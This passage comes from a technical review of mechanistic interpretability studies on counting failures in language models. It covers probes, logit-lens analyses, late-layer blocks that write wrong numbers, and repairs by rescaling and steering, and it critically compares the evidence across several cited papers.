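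Garcia's controls partly answer this objection. Retraining the rows for A to D on MMLU lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%, so a new classifier does not automatically beat the original rows. The gain on counting must therefore have come from information the original rows did not use. Rows trained for one digit but assigned to another did no better than chance, and trained rows placed at random non-digit tokens had no effect. These two controls show that disturbing the output layer does not by itself improve counting, but any accurate classifier would produce the same results.

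In the digits-only protocol, the retrained rows were 92% accurate for one item, 100% for two and 80% for three, but accuracy fell to 31% for seven and recovered to 72% for nine. Garcia attributes the low figures to competition from the rest of the vocabulary, since the token "1" ranks 9th before retraining and "7" ranks 70th. But that protocol excludes non-digit tokens, and "9" does better than every digit from 4 to 8 despite having the worst rank of any digit, 93rd.

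A more likely explanation is that the middle counts are hard to classify as separate categories because they have close neighbours on both sides. Vectors for the same count also vary a lot. In entity counting, differences among prompts with the same count made up 84% of the variance in the final vectors, compared with 56% in list-length counting, where retraining worked almost perfectly. Retraining 59 rows instead of nine did not help.

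The repair carried over only partly to other prompts, which suggests that it did not correct a general fault in how the model reads counts. Rows trained on five kinds of thing in natural sentences scored 65.2% on three new kinds, a gain of 53 points. On the synthetic passages, the same rows scored 18.0%, slightly below the unmodified model's 20.7%. Rows trained on synthetic prompts reduced accuracy in the chat format from 91% to 45.6%. These results fit Garcia's view that each format has its own count directions, but one would also expect them from a classifier fitted to one type of prompt.

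Probe injection is weaker evidence still. In the hard version, Garcia rounds the probe's prediction and adds 100 to that digit's score, which guarantees that it scores highest. The digits-only accuracy therefore equals the probe's own, 98.7%, by construction. An equally accurate counter outside the model would give the same result, so this doesn't show that the model itself uses the count. Injecting the output of a random direction left accuracy at the baseline, but this shows only that the probe's predictions depend on its weights.

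A gentler version adds a smaller bonus, spread over the digits near the prediction:

α · exp(−(ĉ − k)² / 2σ²)

where ĉ is the probe's prediction, α sets the size of the bonus and σ, here 0.5, its width. It reached 96.3% in an early experiment and 13.2% in the main one. Garcia explains the second figure by non-digit tokens that remained ahead, yet the paper lists it under the digits-only protocol, where they could not have mattered. Until the two descriptions agree, neither figure says much about the model.

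### Retraining the layers before the output

Retraining the attention and feed-forward layers is a better test because it leaves the original digit rows in place. Garcia retrained different parts of Qwen3-8B on entity counting, then measured accuracy in free generation and the correct digit's logit lens rank at layer 35 (rank 1 is best).

| Part retrained | Accuracy | Rank of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
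| Feed-forward layers | 96.0% | 3,384 |
| Attention outputs | 87.0% | 22 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |

Garcia had expected queries and values to be the best place to intervene. The blog post lists the feed-forward result among the project's "honest failures", and Garcia argues there that these layers improve the model's general capacity while retraining attention corrects the route to the digit rows. Garcia's evidence is that queries and values have the better rank. But the table does not support using rank to measure whether a readout works, because the part with the best rank had the worst accuracy, and vice versa. Each row comes from a single run, and the 63.5% for queries and values is far below the 94.5% to 97.0% that Garcia reports for the same method elsewhere.

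The ranks are also puzzling. Under greedy decoding, the digit a model writes is the top-ranked token at that position. If a model gives the right digit 96% of the time, that digit can have a rank of 3,384 only if the lens was applied at another position, for example before a space or newline, or to something other than the final output. The ranks for the unmodified model also conflict. In one analysis, the correct digit ranks between 9th and 93rd in the vocabulary, depending on the count, but the logit lens at layer 35 gives it a median rank of 55,980. This disagreement matters because Garcia's main evidence for a corrected route is the fall from 55,980 to 1 after attention retraining.

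Retraining only the feed-forward layers was enough for the model to count accurately with its original digit rows. The rows can therefore select the right number if the earlier layers deliver a suitable vector. This is consistent with a mismatch between the earlier layers and the rows, which changing either one could repair. Training on counting prompts may also have taught the model to answer immediately with a digit, which alone would raise its accuracy in free generation.

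### The same rows on natural prompts

With its digit rows unmodified, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of Garcia's natural-language prompts correctly, but it usually fails on synthetic passages. The average cosine between the count probe and the digit rows was nearly the same on both (0.015 and 0.016), so it cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

Garcia gives two replies. The first is that natural counting questions probably resemble the training data, so the model may have learned a route for them that the probe's direction does not capture. This is plausible, but it would mean that the cosine misses a route that works. The second is that the chat format lets the model write other tokens before the number. Garcia allowed up to 15 tokens for the natural prompts and scored the first integer among them, whereas the 13.7% comes from a choice among digits at a fixed position. The two accuracies therefore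 differ in protocol as well as wording, and some of the 75-point gap may have nothing to do with how the passages describe the animals.

In a more closely matched comparison, the chat template raised the average cosine from 0.0101 to 0.0152 and digits-only accuracy from 48.8% to 65.5%. Garcia's account predicts a higher cosine, and the cosine rose in 29 of 37 layers. Still, both averages are about as small as the cosines of random directions.

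The list-length and letter-counting results also indicate that some information about the count reaches the output layer. The original rows gave the right digit for 57.7% of lists and 49.3% of words, about five times the rate of guessing. A weak signal from the count could produce this pattern, and so could a correct signal that late layers sometimes override with another number.

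## Late layers that write the wrong number

Even with well-aligned digit rows, a model would answer wrongly if one of its last layers raised a wrong number's score or lowered the right one's. Venkatesh argues that this happens in repeated-token counting. In the main example, Llama-3.2-1B counts ten copies of "apple", separated by spaces, as 8.

### Ten apples in Llama-3.2-1B

Venkatesh followed this answer through the model's 16 layers, applying the logit lens at the answer position before each layer, after its attention and after its feed-forward block. He compared only the tokens for the numbers 1 to 19. Up to layer 12, the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary is not a number, so the leading number means little there. From layer 13 onwards, the highest-scoring token is a number, at first "12". "12" still leads after layer 14's attention, but "8" overtakes it once the feed-forward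 block adds its output, and "8" leads from then on. "10" is among the top five tokens in these last layers but never leads.

The block can cause this switch without removing anything from the residual stream. It adds a vector m to the existing vector h, and "8" overtakes "12" when

[r(8) − r(12)] · m > [r(12) − r(8)] · h

where r(k) is the output row for the number k, with the fixed weights of the final normalisation folded in. The left side is the block's preference for 8 over 12, and the right side is the lead that 12 had before.

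Venkatesh calls such a block a writer and found one in each of the three models that miscount the ten apples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the block in layer 26 of 28 switches the answer to 14, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the block in layer 24 of 28 switches it to 8. The three writers are 86% to 93% of the way through their networks. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which count the apples correctly, show no such switch.

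The similar depths may partly reflect the method. In the three failing models, number tokens first rank highest at 75% to 81% of depth, so the logit lens could hardly reveal a layer that writes the wrong number much earlier. The top answer also changes more than once in the larger Llama. Layer 22 makes it 14, layer 24 changes it to 10, which is correct, and layer 26 changes it back to 14.

### Was a correct count overwritten?

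Venkatesh concludes that the late block overwrites a correctly encoded count. The table shows what happens at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B when the number of apples changes. For the last column, Venkatesh set the block's output to zero.

| Apples | Leading number before the block | After the block | Model's answer | Answer without the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
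| 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The leading number before the block is 12 for every length from 8 to 15, so it does not depend on the count over this range. The block replaces this 12 with a wrong number when there are twelve apples, and with the correct number, 8, when there are eight.

Removing the block never corrects a wrong answer, and it makes the one right answer wrong. For the ten apples it changes nothing, so some other part of the model can produce the 8 without the block. That part may act only when the block is missing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that later components often adjust when an earlier one is removed, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. Zeroing an output can also have misleading side effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zeroing a head can increase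 the right token's lead even when the head had been supporting that token. The jump to 16 therefore shows that the block matters for longer lists, but not what it normally contributes.

The evidence that a late layer writes the wrong number is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. In this model, Venkatesh also tried mean ablation, replacing the output of the layer-26 block with its average on lists of different words.

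| Apples | Leading number before the block | After the block | Answer, block zeroed | Answer, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

With ten apples, the right number has the highest score before the block, but 14 does after it. Both kinds of ablation moved the scores towards the right answer at all six lengths tested, and mean ablation moved them further. With mean ablation, the model answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10 and 12. However, this model answers 11 when given ten different words, so the substituted average may favour 11.

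The leading number before the block is also only a rough estimate. It is 6 for seven apples, 8 for nine, and 10 for ten, eleven and twelve. For seven apples, the block corrects the 6 to 7. Because the block improves the answer on a short list and worsens it on a longer one, it is hard to describe as a component that simply suppresses counting.

### How a probe can read a count that the lens does not show

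In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe predicts the number of apples with an R² of 0.997 at layer 14, although the logit lens gives 12 every time. The two results are compatible. Suppose that the vector at the answer position is

h(n) = a + n · u

where n is the number of apples and a is the same for every list. The difference between the scores of two numbers j and k is then

[r(j) − r(k)] · a + n · [r(j) − r(k)] · u

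If the first term is much larger than the second, the same number ranks first for every length. A probe's constant b can cancel the contribution of a, and its weights can magnify even a tiny contribution of u. The probe therefore recovers n exactly, while the lens gives 12 for every length.

This also explains why the count stays readable after the block. If the block adds the same vector m to every list, then a becomes a + m and u doesn't change, so a probe fitted after the block gets exactly the same R² as one fitted before it. A fixed push towards 8 would therefore leave a high R² at the writer, so a high R² there doesn't show that the model was about to output the right number.

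Suppose the digit scores followed the nearest-integer rule from the previous section, s(k) = k · c − k²/2, where c is the count, and a late block added a fixed bonus to "8". For "8" to win, the bonus would have to exceed (c − 8)²/2, which is 2 points for ten apples and 24.5 for fifteen. A moderate bonus would therefore change the answer for nine or ten apples but not for fifteen. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for fifteen as well, so either the bonus is very large or the count has little influence on the digit scores. The constant 12 before the block favours the second explanation, which brings the case closer to the misalignment that Garcia describes. The answers stay fixed only up to about 30 items, beyond which they drift to larger numbers.

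The logit lens is also less reliable before the final layers. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix J that estimates how changes at that layer affect the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged. The Jacobian lens could show whether the count in the apple lists influences the answer before number tokens rank highest.

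This problem disappears at the last layer, because the output layer uses the final vector directly. *RepProbe* (2026) tested video models that count repeated actions and found that a linear classifier recovered the count from this vector much more accurately than the models reported it. When the scores of number words were compared, Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen". A number's frequency in the answers was loosely correlated with its frequency in ordinary text (r = 0.41), so a fixed wrong number may partly result from how common that number is in text.

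Llama-3.2-1B loses the right answer more clearly in a different task. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied classification prompts whose labelled examples can lead the model away from the right answer. The logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but by layer 14 this had fallen to 0% in the misleading condition and 49% in the control. On the apple prompt, the right answer never leads and then disappears in this way in the same model.

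Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B also suggest that late layers seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one. The lens accuracy at the answer position falls by only three points after its peak at layer 26. On prompts that the model gets wrong, the right number has the highest digit score in an average of 2.4 of the 36 layers, compared with 15.5 on prompts that it gets right. So in most of these failures, the digit scores rarely favoured the right number to begin with.

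### Separators, wording and digits

Llama-3.2-3B counts ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate them, but not when only spaces do. With spaces, the layer-26 block raises the score of the wrong number relative to the right one by 1.75. With the other separators, the block lowers that relative score by 2.1 to 4.1. Venkatesh infers that the block responds to the format of one word repeated with only spaces in between.

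The other models' results don't fit such a simple rule. Llama-3.2-1B still answers 8 with every separator, and commas make it miscount ten different words that it counts correctly with spaces. Venkatesh reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B answers correctly with commas in one test but with none of the separators in another. The prompts may explain this difference, because the instruction in the first test may also have mentioned commas.

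The answer also depended on how the question was worded. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 10 for two of five wordings, but answered 8 for two others and 14 for the original. With the "how many times" wording, the block still pushed towards the wrong answer, by 1.06, but the model answered 10. With the "tally" wording, 8 was the leading answer both before and after the block, but the model still answered 10, so at least in that case the last two layers determined the answer.

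Venkatesh also replaced "apple" with other tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, using ten copies of each. The model answered 8 for "cat", "the", "a" and "X", 10 for "1" and "0", and 9 for "7". Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the model has learned to associate repeated words, but not repeated digits, with a fixed number. But because every list had ten items, a model that always answered 10 for ones and zeros would get the same results on them as one that counted correctly. Testing lists of nine or eleven digits would show whether the model's answer changes with the length of the list.

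Most of these findings come from a single prompt per condition. Venkatesh repeated each run with ten random seeds, but the models always chose the highest-scoring token, so every repetition had to give the same answer. The repetitions confirm that the errors are reproducible, but they don't show whether they occur with other prompts.

### Letters in words

Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern in character counting, with much more data. Probes trained on the models' activations at the end of the word usually recovered the number of letters, but the models' answers were barely better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

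To find where the right answer loses, the researchers tracked

Δp = P(model's answer) − P(correct answer)

through the layers with the logit lens, on about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly. The gap grew mainly at the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer 9, and the last feed-forward block 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the late growth came from the last feed-forward block, which added 7.5 points.

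Datta and colleagues call these components negative circuits because they suppress the right answer. But a growing gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers does not by itself show suppression. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 30% to 60% and the right answer's from 20% to 30%, the gap grows by 20 points even though the right answer has become more likely. The gap also has to end up positive, because the researchers chose only prompts that the model answered incorrectly. Most of the growth is bound to appear in late layers, because the lens gives number tokens little probability in early ones.

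Their activation patching doesn't depend on this measure. They copied activations from one prompt into another with a different word or letter, and measured how far the scores moved towards the first prompt's correct count. Patching one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the scores 10% to 15% in the wrong direction, which is direct evidence that this head pushes the model away from the right answer. The head's location is less certain, because the paper places it in layer 32 and calls that the final layer, but the model has 36 layers. No head stood out as carrying the letter count to the answer position, and the small positive effects were scattered over many layers.

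Late suppression also occurs outside counting. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens are most common in the last layers, where they may remove unsuitable tokens or reduce overconfidence. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 lowers the scores of correct facts. It proposes that the block pulls the prediction towards the average over the training text, which avoids large losses when the model is overconfident. A similar pull could explain why Qwen prefers "1", since most letters that occur in a word occur only once. The block would then reduce the typical error on ordinary text and make predictions worse only on questions like these.

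Larger models did no better in this test. Datta and colleagues compared models of 2 or 3 billion parameters with models of 7 to 9 billion from the same families and found the same late growth of the gap and the same kinds of fixed or random answers. They conclude that the failure is structural and that scale does not fix it, which is a broad conclusion from a comparison that stops at 9 billion parameters. Late suppression also can't explain every error, because some of the count is already lost between the word and the end of the prompt.

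### One repair, several models

If a late block writes the wrong number, weakening or reversing its output should help correct the answer, and the same repair might work in any model that makes the same mistake. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this on models that tend to miscount odd-length lists as even.

They first found signs of a late change. For eleven-item lists, they supplied the first digit of the answer, "1", and measured the probabilities for the second. Qwen 2.5 32B gave "2" a probability of 88.5% and the correct "1" only 11.1%. When Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B answered incorrectly for lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, the logit lens ranked the correct second digit above the wrong one at intermediate layers and below it only near the end. Their errors therefore look more like a genuine late reversal than Llama-3.2-1B's do.

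The repair multiplied the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5, which removed the block's contribution and pushed half as far in the opposite direction. In a first trial, it fixed six of eight failures in Qwen 2.5 32B. A trial of the same size in Gemma suggested a success rate of about 69%.

Those figures were too optimistic because the researchers had picked the best of many layers using the same few examples on which they measured the repair. They then used all the failures on odd-length lists of common words, about 100 per model. They split these failures randomly into halves, chose the best layer on one half, measured the repair on the other, and repeated this 20 times. The next table shows these results and the best results of steering, their second repair.

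| Model | Failures tested | Fixed by rescaling | Fixed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 102 | 20% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 103 | 25% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 5.5% | 28% |

Gemma makes the same odd-to-even mistake as the Qwen models, but rescaling hardly helps it. Similar errors can therefore have different causes inside the network, or at least need different repairs. Even within Qwen 2.5 32B, different analyses pointed to different layers (49, 52 and 62 of 64) as the one that writes the wrong number.

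The repair also broke more answers than it fixed in Qwen 2.5 32B, spoiling 182 right answers and correcting 84 wrong ones. If these figures refer to the full set of 1,300 prompts, it corrected about 22% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 20% of the right ones. It would then be little better than a disturbance that changes a fifth of all answers, right or wrong.

Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the block's output by factors from 0 to 1.25. Over this range, accuracy on even lengths rose from 75.5% to 86.5% while accuracy on odd lengths fell from 65.3% to 58.1%. They don't say which factors produced these figures, but their results imply that the unmodified model scored about 84% on even lengths and 59% on odd ones, close to the 86.5% and 58.1% pair. The other pair therefore probably comes from a weakened block. If so, the block favours even numbers, and weakening it raises accuracy on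 odd lengths but lowers it on even ones.

Steering involves a similar trade. The researchers added

β · [μ(N) − μ(ŷ)]

to the activations at the answer position, where μ is the average activation for lists of a given length, N is the true length, ŷ is the model's wrong answer and β is 2, 4 or 8. This fixed more errors than rescaling did in all three models. But when they steered Gemma away from the nearest of its favoured numbers on lists it had counted correctly, its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 35%. The method also requires knowing both the right answer and the wrong one in advance, so it can test a mechanism but can't serve as a practical repair.

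Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict which models rescaling would help. In the first models, rescaling seemed to work better when the wrong answers were concentrated on a few neighbouring numbers. Mistral-Small-24B has a gap of about 28 points between even and odd lengths, but its wrong answers are more spread out, so the rule they had fixed in advance predicted almost no benefit. Rescaling instead fixed 28% of the failures, slightly more than in either Qwen model. The concentration of errors therefore doesn't reliably indicate the mechanism that causes them.

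### Before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, strengthens some of these number preferences. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the gap between even and odd lengths on common words grew from 22 points in the base model to 53 after instruction tuning, and the 32B model changed similarly. The share of wrong answers that were 8, 12 or 14 rose from 45% to 65% in the 14B model and from 45% to 72% in the 32B model.

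OLMo 2 32B has more public checkpoints, so its change is easier to date. The base model gave one particular mid-sized number in 7% of its wrong answers. That share rose to 17% after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and to 28% in the final version. The researchers looked in the preference data for an excess of that number in the preferred answers and found none. They could not use the checkpoint from just before preference training because it almost always refused to give a number and offered to write a Python program instead.

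These comparisons cover only the models' answers, so they don't show whether a late block became stronger during post-training. Datta and colleagues looked inside the models and found the same late growth of the gap before and after instruction tuning. But most of the tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 instead of giving their base model's usual answers, and their accuracy stayed at around 40% or below.

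## Counting compared with arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

In entity counting, a probe at the answer position finds the right number almost every time, whether or not the model then writes it. This may not be true for a sum or a word problem, where the model has to calculate with the numbers it reads. Garcia compared several tasks in Qwen3-8B, testing separately whether a ridge probe can read the answer before the model replies and whether the model gives that answer.

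### Readable answers and given answers

All the answers in the table are single digits. DROP is a reading test whose questions often require counting or calculating from a passage, and GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems.

| Task | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single-digit addition | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| List length | 100.0% | 57.7% |
| Letters in a word | 96.8% | 49.3% |
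| Entity counting | 98.7% | 13.7% |
| DROP | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| GSM8K | 15.8% | 9.6% |

The probe does about equally well on addition and entity counting, but the model's accuracy on the two tasks differs by 80 percentage points. Some of this difference comes from the format. A digit is the natural next token after "3+4=", and the correct digit scored higher than every other token in 88.7% of additions, but never after Garcia's animal passages.

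Language models don't seem to use a separate pathway to output counts. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, looked for the directions that carry a count into the answer in six open-weight models. Activity along these directions builds up over a few late layers, and at nearly the same depth when the model only copies or looks up a number from the prompt. Since models copy numbers well, counting errors probably arise before this shared pathway or as the count enters it.

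On DROP the probe's R² was about 0.21, and on GSM8K it was close to zero. In Garcia's two GSM8K tests, R² was at most 0.016 on 252 problems and ranged from about −0.1 to 0.06 over five runs on a larger set of 1,360. In the larger test, the probe was right 15.8% of the time and the model 9.6%. But with an R² near zero, the probe did little more than predict the average, and guessing one common digit every time could be right as often.

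The multiple-choice exam MMLU serves as a control in which the output layer is already aligned. Retraining the rows for its answer letters only made the model worse, so Garcia's methods don't find a gap between probe and model in every task. But the control doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the probe itself fails.

The perfect score on addition is weaker evidence than it looks. If the activations contain a copy of each number, a linear probe can do the adding itself:

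w · h = a + b

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that an ordinary probe reads both numbers of a bare addition with 96% to 100% accuracy, so a linear probe may be able to produce the sum from copies of those numbers alone. The same applies to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), in which a linear probe reads the step between the numbers of a sequence before the model continues it, because a difference is also a weighted sum of two copied numbers. No single weighted sum solves GSM8K, because its problems require different operations, such as multiplication and subtraction. The contrast between the top and the bottom of the table may therefore come partly from which answers a linear probe can calculate from copied numbers, rather than from what the model has worked out.

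### What a failed probe shows

Garcia infers that the activations at the end of the prompt don't contain a multi-step answer because the model hasn't computed it yet. This is plausible, since the model did no better than chance when choosing among the digits. But a probe can also fail because it has too few training examples, because the wording varies too much, or because the answer is in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

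Each run of the larger GSM8K test trained the probe's 4,096 weights on 150 problems. Probes can work with few examples, as Venkatesh's did with twelve prompts, but those prompts differed only in the number of repeated words. Every word problem has its own story, which also changes the activations. DROP had 800 training questions but the same difficulty.

Merin measured this difficulty with a value the model doesn't have to compute, the last digit of a number in a GSM8K question. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, so any later difference in the activations had to come from it. A probe given the activations minus each question's average identified the digit at the last prompt token 79% to 88% of the time, on average, in three models. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times, this probe was right 92% to 97% of the time. An ordinary probe,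 which uses one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even after training on 45,249 questions, its accuracy was at most 52%.

So a probe trained on 150 problems would probably miss even a digit that the model had copied from the question. Its failure to find the answer is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is absent. However, Merin did not test Qwen3-8B, and a probe might detect a computed answer more easily than a copied digit.

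Different controls would separate the explanations.

| Reason for the failure | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train a counting probe on equally few varied prompts, and add word problems to the other | The counting probe also fails, and the other keeps improving |
| Varied wording | Use versions of each problem that differ only in their numbers | The probe succeeds once the researcher subtracts each problem's average |
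| A non-linear code | Try a classifier, a circular probe or a small neural network | It succeeds on new problems where ridge regression fails |
| No answer yet | Plant a known signal, then patch whole activations between problems | The probe finds the planted signal but no natural one, and patches don't carry an answer |

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran two of these controls on puzzles with several candidate answers. At certain points in the written reasoning, their probe identified Qwen3.5-4B's final answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Adding the right candidate's vector to the activations raised the probe's accuracy to 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Any similar signal that the model produces itself must therefore be very weak at those points, though the model could store the answer in another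 form. They also tried larger probes on activations from before the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 30% to 96% on the training puzzles but never exceeded 19.3% on new ones, so the larger probes were only memorising more of the training puzzles.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies an activation from a written GSM8K solution into the last token of a prompt for a direct answer. If the model then answers correctly, it can use such information at that position, so its failure without the copied activation is more likely to mean that the information was missing from that position.

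When prompts differ only in their numbers, a probe for a + b may be detecting a and b separately rather than their sum. Merin found that every token he varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. He therefore compares problems that add with problems that subtract, because changing the operation should change a computed result but not copies of the inputs. In Ouro-1.4B, an unwritten intermediate sum passed this test just before the last digit of the answer. The effect made up less than 1% of the variance left after removing the copies, and swapping it between problems changed the answer in only 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random swap.

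### Numbers stored as digits and angles

A model can also easily use a number that is hard to read with a magnitude probe. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make in addition. When the right answer is 833, a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. This pattern is easier to explain if the model represents each digit separately than if it represents the total as one noisy quantity.

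They trained probes to place each digit d on a circle:

(cos 36°d, sin 36°d)

The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers held out from training in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 points was right less than 1% of the time. The digit circles also affect the output. When the model had to compute 375 + 0, the researchers turned the tens digit halfway round its circle, from 7 to 2, which should change the answer to 325. Across all numbers and digits, such edits produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of trials and came close in about half. The edits may often miss because the model also holds the number in other forms, or because it passed some of it on before the edit.

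A worked example shows how badly a magnitude probe can do on such a code. Suppose the activations contain only the two circle coordinates of a digit, and all ten digits are equally common. The best linear prediction is

d̂ = 4.5 − 3.24 · sin(36°d + 18°)

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

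The probe cannot tell 0 from 4 or 1 from 3, and no prediction comes closer than half a unit to the true digit. Yet the two coordinates identify every digit perfectly. An output layer could give digit k the score

cos(36°d) · cos(36°k) + sin(36°d) · sin(36°k) = cos(36°(d − k))

which is highest when k equals d. A linear classifier with one score per digit would therefore succeed where a linear magnitude probe fails.

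Still, the R² in this example is 0.63, so a simple circle does not explain an R² near zero on GSM8K. A separate direction for every digit would not explain it either, because a linear probe could weight each direction by its digit's value. A non-linear code seems less likely than the other explanations to account for the GSM8K result by itself.

The type of probe matters more for larger numbers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other probes recovered the model's output accurately in deeper layers. Wave-like codes for numbers are also widespread. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes built from sine waves could read the input numbers in six models from three families. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025)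 reports that OLMo 2 32B was the one clear exception among the models it surveyed. OLMo 2 32B was also the least accurate at direct counting in Ait Hou and colleagues' comparison, though one case can't show that the two are connected.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked out how models calculate with such a code. They fitted the activations for a number a with a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

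h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a fitted matrix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle. For 7 + 8, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252° and 288°. Their sum is 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 25.2° and 28.8°, and their sum of 54° is the position of 15. The circle with period 10 determines the last digit of the answer, and the circle with period 100 determines its rough size.

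In GPT-J, an older open-weight model, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into token scores. The researchers tested the helix by patching its fitted values, instead of the real activations, into a prompt with a different first number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix did less well at multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 7.86), so it doesn't capture everything that models represent about numbers.

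Adding angles requires multiplying activations, since

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Finding a sum encoded as a position on a circle at the last token is better evidence that the model has added than finding the sum's magnitude. A linear probe could compute the magnitude itself from copies of the two numbers, but it couldn't compute the position on the circle. Nobody has made the corresponding comparison for counts. However, a code that represents each digit separately would fit the errors Gemini 3.7 Flash makes on long lists, where the count is off by exactly 100 but the last digit is right.

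### When the parts of a sum become readable

Multi-step sums in a fixed format avoid most of the problems with GSM8K. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The models copied out the equations, wrote B=5 and A=1+5, and ended with A=6. The researchers trained a separate linear classifier for every token, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sums shared between the two sets.

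Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the classifiers' accuracy was at most 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. It reached 100% for both during the written steps. The low figures are unlikely to come from a poor method, because in an easier version that stated B=2 outright, the classifiers predicted B perfectly while the model was still processing the prompt. For A, five of the nine models had the same score before writing, 17.8%, which suggests that the classifiers were predicting the most common value. These results support the claim that the final answer has not formed by the end of the prompt much more strongly than the GSM8K result does.

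Exactly when a value becomes readable is less informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, B passed the researchers' 90% threshold one token before the model wrote the 5. The activations must contain a 5 at that point, whether or not the model has computed B's value. Han and colleagues measured a strong effect of this kind in Qwen3.5-4B. At tokens just before the model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1%.

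Kudo and colleagues also patched activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. Patches in the written steps changed the final answer, but patches in the prompt had little effect. When the model wrote the 5 in A=1+5, it reused its written result, B=5, instead of calculating 2+3 again. But the written steps repeat the equations from the prompt, so the model can answer without using the originals even if it had already done some of the work while reading them.

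When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, without written steps, it still solved 77.8% of these problems, although a classifier could read the answer only 40.8% of the time before the model started its reply. The reply begins with "A=", so the model has two more tokens to finish the sum.

Merin also examined direct answers to these problems. An ordinary probe read B at the last prompt token up to 58% of the time. Merin then replaced the activations in every layer at all five positions between the equation for B and the token before the answer, using activations from a paired problem. If the model had carried B forward through those positions, the answer should have changed to match the other problem's B. It did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing one of the original numbers at its own token worked in 88% to 90%. The model apparently goes back to the original numbers when it answers.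 In another comparison, the patch transferred the other problem's full answer in 8% of pairs, so the model may still form a weak early version of the final answer.

Models can still work out some intermediate results without writing them down. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B name the capital of a given city's country, which requires it to identify the country first. Swapping the directions that represent the country at the city's last token changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than a random swap did. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the whole activation there, at the depth tested, changed nothing, so the model was using the country at the city's token instead.

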